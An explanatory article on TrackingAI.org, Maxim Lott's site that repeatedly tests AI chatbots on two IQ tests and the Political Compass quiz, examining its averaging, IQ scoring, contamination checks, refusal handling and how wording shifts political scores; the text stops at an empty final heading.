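# TrackingAI.org: how Maxim Lott's dashboard follows the IQ scores and political answers of AI models

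## What TrackingAI is and how it re-tests models

TrackingAI is a public website that repeatedly asks AI chatbots the same questions and charts their answers. The journalist Maxim Lott started it in 2023 to follow the chatbots' political opinions. It has since added two IQ tests and charts of how fast each model answers and how much its answers cost.

Lott has worked as executive producer of Stossel TV, the video channel of the American commentator John Stossel, and publishes data articles in a newsletter called Maximum Truth. His earlier data sites include Election Betting Odds, which turns betting-market prices into each candidate's chance of winning, and Tax Plan Calculator, which let Americans estimate what the 2017 tax bill would do to their own taxes. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lott reports 25 million unique visits to the first and more than 2 million uses of the second. He also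 shares his opinions there, writing that the calculator made clear that the bill cut taxes for almost everyone, "contrary to media coverage at the time". A reader might reasonably wonder whether the political charts lean his way. Lott took the political questions from the Political Compass test, a much older online quiz of 62 statements, rather than writing them himself, and anyone can read the models' answers.

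The idea came from David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who made some of the first political maps of chatbots. In a later study of a wider range of language models, Rozado (2024) recounts that tests from the weeks after ChatGPT's release found left-leaning answers. Such a test describes only the models of that month, and companies keep changing their models, often without changing the name. Lott explains in *About TrackingAI* that he wanted to make these changes easier to follow. Asking the same systems the same questions at regular intervals and keeping every answer is usually called longitudinal monitoring.

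Lott paid for the site himself. He says he knows only basic coding, so he hired Hans FZ Lorenzana, a computer science graduate of the University of the Cordilleras in the Philippines, to build it. Readers can support the project by buying a subscription to Maximum Truth.

At first the site covered only politics. The episode note for Lott's February appearance on the podcast The Political Orphanage (2024) described a website charting the political orientation of language models and did not mention IQ. He published a ranking of AIs by IQ the next month. By the time OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, he had a second, newly written IQ test, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that o1 also led on that test. Lott's early plans also included a maths test and a quiz on AI alignment, but he still lists both as ideas, with no release date.

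IQ tests are scaled so that the average person scores 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. By Scientific American's figures, a score of 120 puts someone in roughly the top 10 percent, and 133 in about the top 1 percent. The Political Compass test gives two scores, one on an economic axis from left to right and one on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

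### How often the site re-tests

It is hard to tell how often TrackingAI re-tests models. In *Monitoring Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, an older page of the archive, Lott wrote, "This site quizzes AIs every day". A banner on that page announces Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, so the claim was still up around the middle of that year. A press report from the same year said the tests were weekly. On the current About page, Lott doesn't promise any interval and tells readers to check the recorded date of each result.

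"Every day" and "every week" could both have been true if the site asked each model a few questions a day and finished a whole test about once a week, but that is a guess. The site's "political question of the day" fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence of how often a model responds to all 62 statements.

The IQ tests give a better clue about the schedule. On Thursday, 17 April 2025, CryptoSlate published *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, about a model OpenAI had released that week. The article described the 136 as a seven-run rolling average, but at one run a day there had not been time for seven runs. Either the site ran the test several times in quick succession, or the average contained fewer than seven runs, which Lott's rules allow. In both cases, the site tested a new and newsworthy model without waiting for its turn in an even schedule.

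Each political answer in the archive carries a date and time, so readers can work out the time between tests for a given model and period. But there is no basis for assuming that this interval is the same for every model, or the same now as in 2024. The interval matters for a site meant to catch change, because a model could get worse and recover between two tests without the chart showing it.

### What the averages smooth and what they hide

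A chatbot does not give the same answers every time, even when the model hasn't changed, because it picks its words partly at random. A single test result is therefore a noisy measurement. In March 2024, Lott allowed for this by giving each AI the IQ test twice and averaging the scores. The main IQ chart now normally shows the mean of up to seven of the latest test runs for each model and each test. A test run is one complete sitting of one test by one model on a recorded date. Lott specifies that the seven are runs, not days.

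Suppose a model scored 100 on each of its last seven runs, and then its maker updates it and it scores 121 every time. Each new run replaces a 100 with a 121 in the seven-run average, which raises the average by 21 ÷ 7 = 3 points. The chart shows 103 after the first new run and 109 after the third, and it doesn't reach 121 until the seventh.

Seven runs might take a week, or nearly two months if the site tests weekly. During that time, a sudden jump looks like a steady climb. Neither the old model nor the new one ever scored the 109 in the middle.

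Averaging distorts short-lived faults more. If a bad update drops the same model from 100 to 79 for a single run before the company reverses the change, the average falls to 97 and stays there until the bad run leaves the window seven runs later. Readers see a slight, prolonged dip, although the actual drop was severe and lasted only one run.

Averaging reduces the effect of luck on a model's score. If single runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, the mean of seven independent runs would have a standard deviation of only about 3 (8 divided by the square root of 7). Outsiders can't work out the true figure from the headline chart, which had no margin of error when CryptoSlate looked at it in April 2025. Without one, a gap of two or three points between neighbours on the chart is weak evidence of a real difference. It is even weaker when one of them is a new model with only one run, because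 its score hasn't been averaged.

AI Stupid Level, a tracker that looks for models whose performance has drifted, also uses seven attempts but makes them together. According to its *Methodology*, it attempts every coding task seven times every four hours, takes the median, and publishes a 95 percent interval with each score. This measures the noise at one moment, so a difference between one round and the next is more likely to be a real change in the model. TrackingAI's seven runs are spread over days or weeks, so its score mixes noise with real change. That is fine for ranking models that are not changing much, but it is a poor way to find out which day a model changed.

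The political charts instead show each model's average for the calendar month beside its latest recorded test. If a model scores −4 on the economic axis (negative is left) until the 20th of a 30-day month and stays at −1 afterwards, evenly spaced tests give an average of −3 for that month and −1 for the next. The average lags until the month ends, however many tests the site runs, but the latest test already shows the new position. A large gap between the two figures is a reason to check the individual answers. However, when a model refuses a question, its latest score can rely on an answer it gave earlier.

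### Which models it covers

TrackingAI covered few models at first. The National Pulse's *AI Political Bias Tracker Reveals All Major Models Are Economically and Socially Leftist* listed ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing, Meta's Llama 2, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2, with some minor AIs available as an option. Grok's "Fun Mode" gave separate answers, so the site was already tracking different settings of one product.

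In June 2025, Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) used the site's data to rank 24 models, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. By April 2026, newer models held the top places. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) named Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, GPT 5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Meta's Muse Spark. The most recent list found, dated 16 July 2026, is in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. It includes three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna Max, along with Claude 5 Fable and Claude 4.8 Opus. These are only the leading models, and companies have released newer ones since.

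None of the names on the first list appears among the leaders on the last one. TrackingAI can follow a model only while its maker keeps it available and Lott keeps it listed, which is usually a matter of months. The charts that span years show the best score on the site at each date, so they mostly record newer models replacing older ones. A rising line on these charts is good evidence that the newest models do better on the test than the old ones did, but not that any particular model improved after release. To check that, a reader has to compare the runs of a single entry.

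### Why one model can appear twice

Some models have two entries for the IQ tests. For the verbal entry, the model receives the puzzles described in words, and for the vision entry, it receives them as images. TrackingAI keeps the two sets of results separate.

The split goes back to an experiment that Lott described in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). He had given chatbots an IQ test that asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern, and they had all failed. He noticed from ChatGPT-4's answers that the model sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread, and he wanted to know how much of the failure was "bad thinking" and how much was "bad vision". So he rewrote all 35 puzzles of the Mensa Norway test, a public online IQ test, as verbal descriptions, aiming to make each precise enough that a smart blind person could draw the puzzle from it. ChatGPT-4, which had been impossible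 to score on the images, averaged 13 right answers out of 35 over two sittings, for an estimated IQ of 85.

A real strength of the experiment is that it separates seeing what is in a picture from finding the rule, which a picture test measures together. But whoever writes the description has to decide what the parts of the picture are and which of their features to mention, and a person taking the ordinary test has to do that alone. The verbal score therefore measures something narrower than a human IQ score does, namely how well the model finds the rule once someone has told it what is on the page. The vision entry is closer to what people do, because the model has to interpret the picture itself.

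For a while, text entries scored far higher than vision entries. In April 2025, the text entry for OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the Mensa Norway test and the vision entry scored 86, a gap of more than two standard deviations. On the second, unpublished test, they scored 107 and 97. Two months later, the top ten in Voronoi's ranking were all still text-only. When a model's text and vision entries use the same underlying model, a difference in training can't explain the gap, and misread pictures are the simpler explanation. CryptoSlate had suggested that training a model on images as well as text might make its reasoning less efficient.

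The gap between the vision and text versions later narrowed. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* listed the vision version of GPT-5.2 Pro at 135, not far behind the text version. In July 2026, the vision versions of GPT-5.6 matched the text versions on the unpublished test, although both had reached the highest score that test can report. TrackingAI's home page now leads with the vision results.

The double entries also make it easy to misquote the site. In April 2026 CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* put the model's score at 150, while Pulse reported a top AI score of 145 on the same test, shared by GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision) and one other model. The difference may come from the entries, the dates, or both. Readers can check a TrackingAI score only if it is quoted with its test, entry and date.

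### What a reader can check

The older archive page listed the full text of every reply to the political questions, along with its date and time, the model, the question, the quiz the question came from and the number of tries it took to get a reply. Visitors could filter by model, test or date, or compare all the models' answers to one question. The current site still has a searchable history and a question-by-question comparison.

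It also shows the recorded prompt for some answers, which is the exact set of instructions the model received. Lott prints an example of the political prompt but warns that it preserves the original format, and that for a particular result readers should look up the prompt on record where there is one. If the wording of the instructions changed between two dates, a model's score could move without any change in the model, and readers could not tell from the chart alone whether the prompt or the model had changed.

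Readers can look up how each model answered the public Mensa Norway IQ puzzles. A chart shows the percentage of vision models that got each question right, and selecting a question shows which models solved it and which did not. For the unpublished test, Lott releases the scores but not the questions, the images or the models' answers.

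## What the IQ panel measures

Both of TrackingAI's IQ tests consist of pattern puzzles. In the Mensa Norway test, the taker sees a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and chooses which of six shapes belongs there. According to Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, people get 25 minutes for the 35 puzzles, which get harder towards the end but all count equally. The test deducts no points for wrong answers.

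The Mensa Norway test is a practice test, with questions and scoring written by Olav Hoel Dørum. Mensa International hosts a copy "for entertainment purposes only" and doesn't accept the result for membership. Mensa Norway says the score gives an indication of general cognitive abilities but is no substitute for a professional test, so even a person's score is a rough estimate.

### Turning pictures into text

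Lott first showed chatbots the puzzles as pictures, which measured almost nothing. By his count, ChatGPT-4 answered 39 of 196 questions correctly across several tests, when random guessing would get about 34 right. The following week, in March 2024, he published results for the Mensa Norway puzzles described in words.

In Mensa Norway's practice example, every shape is black and each row repeats a single shape, so the missing shape matches the others in its row. A worded version (an illustration, not Lott's text) might read: "Top row: three black circles. Middle row: three black squares. Bottom row: two black triangles, then an empty box." Someone looking at the picture has to notice that the shapes in a row are the same, while the worded version reveals this by using the same noun for all of them.

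Other puzzles are probably harder in words. If the lines in two boxes combine to make the figure in the third, a person can see the overlap at a glance, but a model reading a description has to keep track of where every line sits. So whether putting a puzzle into words helps may depend on the puzzle.

Researchers had already seen models do better with symbols than with pictures. In December 2022, psychologists at UCLA gave GPT-3.5 a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic test of this type, and it outperformed people on some of the tasks. A few months later, Microsoft gave its Kosmos-1 model Raven's puzzles as images, and it scored only 9.3 percentage points above chance. These were different models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit what Lott found.

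The objection that describing the puzzles in words does part of the solving for the model is much weaker now, because the best models given the puzzles as images score almost as high as the best models given them in words.

### Turning right answers into IQ points

Mensa Norway only reports scores between 85 and 145. ChatGPT-4's average of 13 right answers was just enough for an 85, and Lott needed a way to score the chatbots that did worse. He noticed that each right answer near the bottom of the scale was worth 3 points, so he continued downwards at the same rate:

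IQ = 85 + 3 × (right answers − 13)

With six options per puzzle, a random guesser gets 35 ÷ 6 = 5.83 right on average. That is 7.17 fewer than the 13 that earn a score of 85, and at 3 points per puzzle the guesser's score is 85 − 3 × 7.17 = 63.5. Lott told readers to treat 63.5 as the baseline, because a model would average that score just by answering each puzzle with a random letter.

Voronoi (2025) reported that the vision entries for GPT-4o and Grok-3 Think had scored 63 and 60, the lowest of all the models in its ranking. Guessing produces scores like these, though on a scale made for people they look like the results of a very weak reasoner. A guesser's result on a single sitting has a standard deviation of about 2.2 right answers, or 6.6 IQ points, so the difference between 63 and 60 is too small to show which model is better. Lott allowed for luck in his first ranking by simulating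 a million random guessers and reporting what share of them each AI beat.

Guessing raises higher scores too. A test-taker who solves 8 or 9 puzzles and guesses on the rest will average about 13 right, which gives an IQ of 85. This doesn't give models an unfair advantage, since Mensa Norway also tells people to guess when they are unsure.

The same formula seems to hold at the top of the scale. OpenAI's o1 got 25 right in September 2024, which the formula converts to 121, and press reports put its score at about 120. A perfect 35 converts to 85 + 3 × 22 = 151, the maximum that Lott gives for the test. But Mensa Norway reports scores only up to 145, which the formula equates with 33 right answers. TrackingAI's scores above 145, like those below 85, therefore appear to come from extending this linear formula beyond the range that Mensa Norway reports.

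### The Offline Test and contamination

The Mensa Norway test is public, so a model's training data may include the questions or answers. Anyone can post a puzzle and its solution online, and a company that trains on web pages could collect them without meaning to. This is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

o1's result made this worth checking. Its score of about 120 came after what Lott described as six months without public progress. o1 also led on the Offline Test, whose questions had never been online. What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120* (2024) reported that its lead over the runner-up was still large, although every model did worse than on the public test. Memorised answers to the public test would have been no use on the new one, so this is good evidence that o1 really was better at such puzzles than its rivals. It is much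 weaker evidence about how high any of the scores should have been. The general drop could mean that all the models had seen the public test, or that the new questions were harder.

Little public information is available about the Offline Test. The Deep Dive credited Lott with creating the questions, while SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* credited "researchers at MaximumTruth.org", the address of Lott's newsletter. CryptoSlate put the number of questions at 100, but that number needs confirming because the same article mistakenly attributed the political test's answer options to the IQ tests.

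It is also unclear how Lott ties Offline scores to the human scale. SupportPlan wrote that the test "was designed to be equivalent in difficulty" to the Mensa one, but confirming that would require trying the questions on people. Lott's About page doesn't describe a human sample. Without one, a score of 116 on the Offline Test can't show that a model did better than a certain percentage of people.

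By April 2025, the two tests were giving quite different scores for the same models. These are CryptoSlate's figures:

| Model | Mensa Norway | Offline Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro (text) | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro (vision) | 86 | 97 | −11 |

o3 scored 20 points higher on Mensa Norway than on the Offline Test, but most of that gap could easily come from the tests' different scales rather than from contamination. A model that gets everything right scores 151 on Mensa Norway and 136 on the Offline Test, so it would have a gap of 15 points even with no contamination. o3 wasn't perfect on either test, so this doesn't tell us how much of its own gap came from the scales.

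The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were 11 points apart on the public test, but GPT-4o dropped 31 points on the Offline Test and Maverick dropped 9. If the Offline Test also has six options per question and a similar scale, GPT-4o's 64 is the score expected from guessing. A model that scores near average on public puzzles but only at the level of guessing on new ones may well have seen the public ones before. This inference has limits, because o1 Pro's vision entry did better on the unpublished questions, which contamination of the public test can't explain. The Offline pictures may have been easier to read, or the result may have been luck.

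Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, used TrackingAI's scores to make a broader case for contamination. Older models still scored fairly well on Mensa Norway, but most of the top performers on the Offline Test were very recent, as we would expect if the older models had learned some of the public answers. Jaš also argued that the Mensa scores were rising faster than the Offline scores, but this is weaker evidence. In Jaš's figures, the best Mensa score rose from about 80 to 140 between May 2024 and September 2025, while the best Offline score rose from about 70 to 125. The difference between gains of about 60 and 55 points is small for two tests with different scales.

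TrackingAI's question-by-question results offer a better way to check whether a model is working out the puzzles or recalling answers. The Mensa Norway puzzles get harder for people as the test goes on, so a model that works them out should make most of its mistakes near the end, while one that has memorized some answers should make mistakes throughout. This check wouldn't be conclusive, because puzzles that are hard for people aren't always hard for machines, but it would avoid comparing two different scales.

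### Record scores and the two ceilings

The best Mensa Norway score rose by about 50 points in two years. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to pass 100, which takes 18 right answers. Analytics Vidhya later reported 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and CryptoSlate reported 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The best Offline Test score did not pass 130 until July 2026, when ETtoday reported 136 for two versions of GPT-5.6.

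| Test | Date | Leading model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa Norway | March 2024 | Claude 3 | above 100 | Lott's first ranking |
| Mensa Norway | September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | What's brewing in AI |
| Mensa Norway | April 2025 | o3 | 136 | CryptoSlate |
| Mensa Norway | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | Analytics Vidhya |
| Mensa Norway | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | CryptoSlate |
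| Offline Test | April 2025 | o3 | 116 | CryptoSlate |
| Offline Test | September 2025 | not named | about 125 | Jaš |
| Offline Test | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 136 | ETtoday |

GPT-5.4 Pro set the last Mensa Norway record with a score of 150, one point below the ceiling of 151. If the averages cover seven full runs, each model answered 245 questions. By Lott's conversion, GPT-5.4 Pro then got two or three wrong, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 147, got nine or ten wrong, a difference of about seven answers.

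IQ tests for people have the same weakness. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* notes that only one or two questions may separate a score of 145 from 150, while the same five points in the middle of the scale may take several. On TrackingAI's version of the Mensa Norway test, each extra correct answer adds 3 points, however hard the puzzle is. There is no reason to think that going from 147 to 150 takes the same improvement in reasoning as going from 97 to 100. The forum post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* makes the more general point that benchmark scores rarely have natural units, so trend lines drawn through them can misrepresent how fast models are improving.

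The GPT-5.6 models scored 136, the highest score the Offline Test can report, so newer models can't score higher. 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, stressed that earlier flagship models had spent a year stuck below 130. That makes the jump to 136 impressive, but its true size is unknown. GPT-5.6 might have barely managed the hardest questions, or it might have been able to answer much harder ones easily. Sol and Terra could also differ a lot in ability.

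The ceiling also means that luck can only lower the average of a model at 136, which can have a bad run but not an unusually good one. Once the leading models reach the ceiling, the line for the best score goes flat however quickly models are improving, so a flat line there doesn't show that AI progress has slowed.

A saturated test still has some uses. It can detect a lasting drop from 136 to 125 as well as it ever did, and such a drop probably means something has gone wrong with the model. It can also track models that haven't reached the ceiling. ETtoday put Claude 5 Fable at 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus between about 117 and 123, so they or their successors still have room to improve on the test. For models tied at the ceiling, TrackingAI's speed and cost figures can show which is faster or cheaper. But Lott would need harder questions to rank the leading models by reasoning.

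### What an IQ score means for a model

IQ scores compare people with others who took the test under the same conditions, but models take it under very different ones. A person has about 43 seconds per puzzle, so some people lose points by running out of time. CryptoSlate pointed out that models get the full prompt instantly and have no comparable limit on processing speed. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results (2023)*, by a writer with clinical training in cognitive testing, says the questions rest on assumptions about working memory and earlier exposure to the material that don't hold for AI. For example, a model can write down all the possible rules instead of having to keep them in mind while checking the grid, as a person does.

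These are good reasons to reject headlines that say a model is smarter than 99 percent of people, but they matter much less when comparing models with each other. If two models get the same questions in the same form and one solves 30 while the other solves 20, the first is better at these puzzles, whatever the human average is. Lott recommends this kind of comparison, and he warns that the scores don't cover every kind of reasoning or guarantee good performance on a user's own tasks. But he reports the results as IQ, which encourages readers to compare models with people, when the number of right answers would be easier to interpret, though less exciting.

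A separate problem is that the Offline Test is secret, so outsiders can't check its questions or answer key. If a puzzle had two defensible answers, a model that gave the unexpected one would unfairly lose points, and nobody outside would know. The perfect scores from July 2026 are some evidence that the key is reliable. GPT-5.6 could reach 136 only by giving the expected answer practically every time, which would be unlikely if the key had many mistakes.

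A perfect score could also mean that the questions have leaked. Testing a model that runs on its maker's servers sends the questions to that company. The answers aren't sent, and there is no evidence that any company has trained on the questions, but the test is less secret than it was in 2024. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI accepts that its precautions can't rule out indirect exposure or models getting used to the format. Lott could deal with much of this by replacing some questions each year and publishing the old ones, which would also let outsiders check their quality.

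Even a perfectly secure test of pattern puzzles would cover only one kind of ability. This matters less when testing people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*, and it is why a short puzzle test can give some indication of a person's wider abilities.

Early chatbots had less even profiles. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, the psychologist Eka Roivainen described giving ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard IQ test in 2023. It got full marks for defining words such as "gadget" and reached the maximum on two other parts, for a verbal IQ of 155. A year later, ChatGPT-4 scored 85 on Lott's worded puzzles. A large vocabulary suggests ability in a person partly because people learn words from limited experience, but a language model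 is trained on far more text than any person could read. The choice of test made a difference of 70 points, so neither score could be taken as a measure of the chatbot's general intelligence.

When GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150, CryptoSlate noted that OpenAI had also reported a record for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a test of professional work, and better-than-human results on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. These results make it less likely that the IQ score reflects only a talent for puzzles. But newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will usually rise together over time. The evidence would be stronger if, among models released in the same few months, those with higher TrackingAI scores also did better at programming or research.

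## What the political panel measures

TrackingAI's political panel scores a model's responses to the statements in the Political Compass test, which, unlike the IQ puzzles, have no right answers. The test has two scores, each between −10 and +10. A negative score means left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

### From a statement to a point on the compass

One of the statements is "The rich are too highly taxed". TrackingAI sends it to the model with an instruction to choose only from Strongly Disagree, Disagree, Agree or Strongly Agree. It also encourages the model to justify its choice in 2 to 5 sentences and asks it to put the answer in bold. Lott says he arrived at this format after extensive testing, because models can be "finicky" about political questions.

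Political Compass keeps its scoring formula secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Each economic statement has more effect because there are fewer of them. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. A model that switches from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" on whether the rich are taxed too highly moves about one point to the right.

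Lott chose the test partly because its questions haven't changed for decades, which makes it easy to compare results over time, but its centre is also decades old. Debevc and colleagues point out that a score of (0, 0) doesn't have to match the average public view in any country today. A model that scores −3 is to the left of the test's zero point, but not necessarily to the left of most voters. This doesn't matter when comparing two models.

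The test has no neutral option, which matters more for chatbots than for people. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the statements and the four options without telling them that they had to choose. Three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. Of 100 sampled replies that chose no option, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Without an instruction like Lott's, the dashboard would have little to chart, but the instruction also makes a model that would normally present both sides appear on the compass as having taken one.

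### When a model refuses

Some models decline to choose even with the instruction. In an older FAQ, Lott explained that the site then asks the same question 10 times. If the model keeps refusing, the site marks the refusal and scores the most recent answer the model did give. On his current About page, Lott doesn't mention the 10 attempts, but he says the site labels these cases "Previous response used for scoring". The site excludes them from the comparison in its political question of the day.

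Asking a question repeatedly makes a model look more willing to answer than it is. A model that refuses nine times out of ten has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of answering at least once in 10 independent attempts. Readers can see the number of tries in the archive, but not from the model's position on the compass.

Reusing an old answer can also hide a change. Suppose that in January a model answers "Strongly Disagree" to the statement about taxing the rich. In February, its maker trains it to stay out of tax debates, and it refuses the question until another update in June, when it answers "Agree". The chart uses the January answer until June and then jumps, so it doesn't show the February change. Even if the model had refused all 18 economic statements from February on, its economic score would have stayed the same.

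Refusals are still common enough for this to matter. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass test and a Pew Research quiz, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. A new model that refuses is even harder to score because it has no earlier answer to reuse, and Lott doesn't explain what the site does in that case. The site could show a range instead of a single point. Three refusals on economic questions would give a range about 3.3 points wide, showing readers how much of the score depends on missing answers.

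### Where the models stand

Lott's original write-up reported that, as of 2023, every major model was economically left-wing and fairly libertarian on social questions. Google's Bard was among the most extreme and Anthropic's Claude among the most moderate. He keeps these findings on the About page as history and sends readers to the charts for current results.

The latest positions are less certain. An online comment from about September 2026 placed GPT-5.6 farthest left on both economic and social questions, and GPT-4o among the most moderate models. The comment gave no scores, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, two OpenAI models are near opposite ends of the range, and you can't predict much about a model's position from which company made it.

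*Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment separate from TrackingAI. Unslop.run, a small lab that makes tools for detecting AI-written content, gave 16 models the Political Compass test 30 times each. Fifteen consistently landed in the left-libertarian quarter, and repeated runs varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Gemini Flash was well to the left of Claude Fable, so Google's and Anthropic's models were in the same order as in 2023. The experiment's author warned that it wasn't fully rigorous.

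The exception was Grok 4.5, which favoured free markets and agreed that the rich are too highly taxed in half of its runs, but took the opposite view in the other half, like the other models on the left. Its average economic score was slightly left of centre, which described neither group of runs. TrackingAI's monthly average could similarly make a model that switches between two positions look like a steady moderate. A reader would have to look at the individual answers to tell the difference.

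Lott offers two explanations for the leftward lean. One is that models absorb the politics of their training text, so if Wikipedia leans left, a model trained on it will too. The other is that companies employ people to rate a model's answers, and the model picks up the politics of the raters or of the rules they follow. TrackingAI can't test either explanation because it records only models' answers, not how companies trained them.

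Rozado found some evidence for the second explanation by giving political tests to chat models and to base models, which have learned from text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The chat models scored left of centre on average, while most base models scored closer to the centre. If the training text fully explained the lean, the base models should have leaned just as far. But a model can also score near the centre because it answers almost at random. Debevc and colleagues found this in the smallest chat model they tested, which gave left-leaning answers no more often than chance.

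### How much the wording matters

The main reason to distrust the scores is that small changes to a question can change a model's answer. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis with one wording, and −3.2 and −4.4 with another. Those two positions are farther apart than Political Compass placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

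Even so, GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. The experiment is strong evidence against putting much weight on the exact score, but it gives little reason to doubt the direction of the model's lean.

The researchers also asked models to write their opinions, for example as a blog post, instead of picking an option. In its written answers, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version. On the economic statements, about two-thirds of its changed answers moved to the right. So the multiple-choice format probably made GPT-3.5 look further left than its writing would have.

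In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked at what else affects the scores. They gave copies of four small open models extra training, each copy on one of eight sets of text, four political and four neutral. Across 2,693 test results, the settings that control how a model picks its words made little difference. The wording of the prompt and the extra training both often had significant effects. Training on neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 comparisons, and training on political text in 13 of 16.

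An update that has nothing to do with politics could therefore move a model on TrackingAI's compass. The chart would correctly show that the model's answers had changed, but it wouldn't show that the company had intended the change.

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues published a broader test of eight open models, trying 300 combinations of language, wording, option order and other features on each. Switching among the 14 languages often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Gemma 3 12B's economic score went from −2.73 to +6.94 when it was told to answer as a believer in laissez-faire, and to −7.42 as a Marxist. TrackingAI's scores therefore describe a model's default answers, and a user who gives a chatbot a role or a political viewpoint may get very different ones.

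They also calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. TrackingAI's prompt lists the options in a fixed order, so a bias toward the first option would affect the social score, but it couldn't explain why models score left economically.

Unslop.run's experiment suggests that such habits have little effect on today's leading models. The lab ran the test another 30 times with the statements reversed, so that a model with a consistent view would have to switch from agreeing to disagreeing. The models' positions barely changed, and shuffling the order of the statements didn't make much difference either.

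### Quiz answers and ordinary conversations

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow part of everyday use. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. It then used GPT-5 to grade the replies for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias.

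OpenAI's questions are closer to what people ask chatbots. But the company wrote the test, based the standard on its own rules and graded the answers with its own model, so a good result mainly shows that ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of neutrality. The 0.01 percent is also low partly because few conversations are politically slanted in the first place. The two tests also measure different things, since a model could present both sides fairly in conversation and still pick the left-wing option whenever a quiz makes it choose.

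A dispute over a Washington Post test in June 2026 shows how much the set-up can matter. The Post asked chatbots more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words, according to *AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's syndicated copy of the article. A reporter scored whether the answers included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning position 80 percent of the time. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

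A critic of the Post's method repeated the test on two models. With the Post's instructions the results were similar, but they changed a great deal as the critic removed the instructions and then some of the questions:

| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-leaning side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning side only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
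| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. For GPT-5.5, 46 points of the drop came from changing the instructions and 18 from changing the questions.

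The lean still appeared when the critic had AI models check the answers for any preference between the two sides. They found at least a slight leftward preference in 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's. A forced choice like TrackingAI's is good at bringing out such a preference, but it doesn't reliably show how balanced the same model would be when asked to explain an issue.

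### Whether a fixed prompt can still show change

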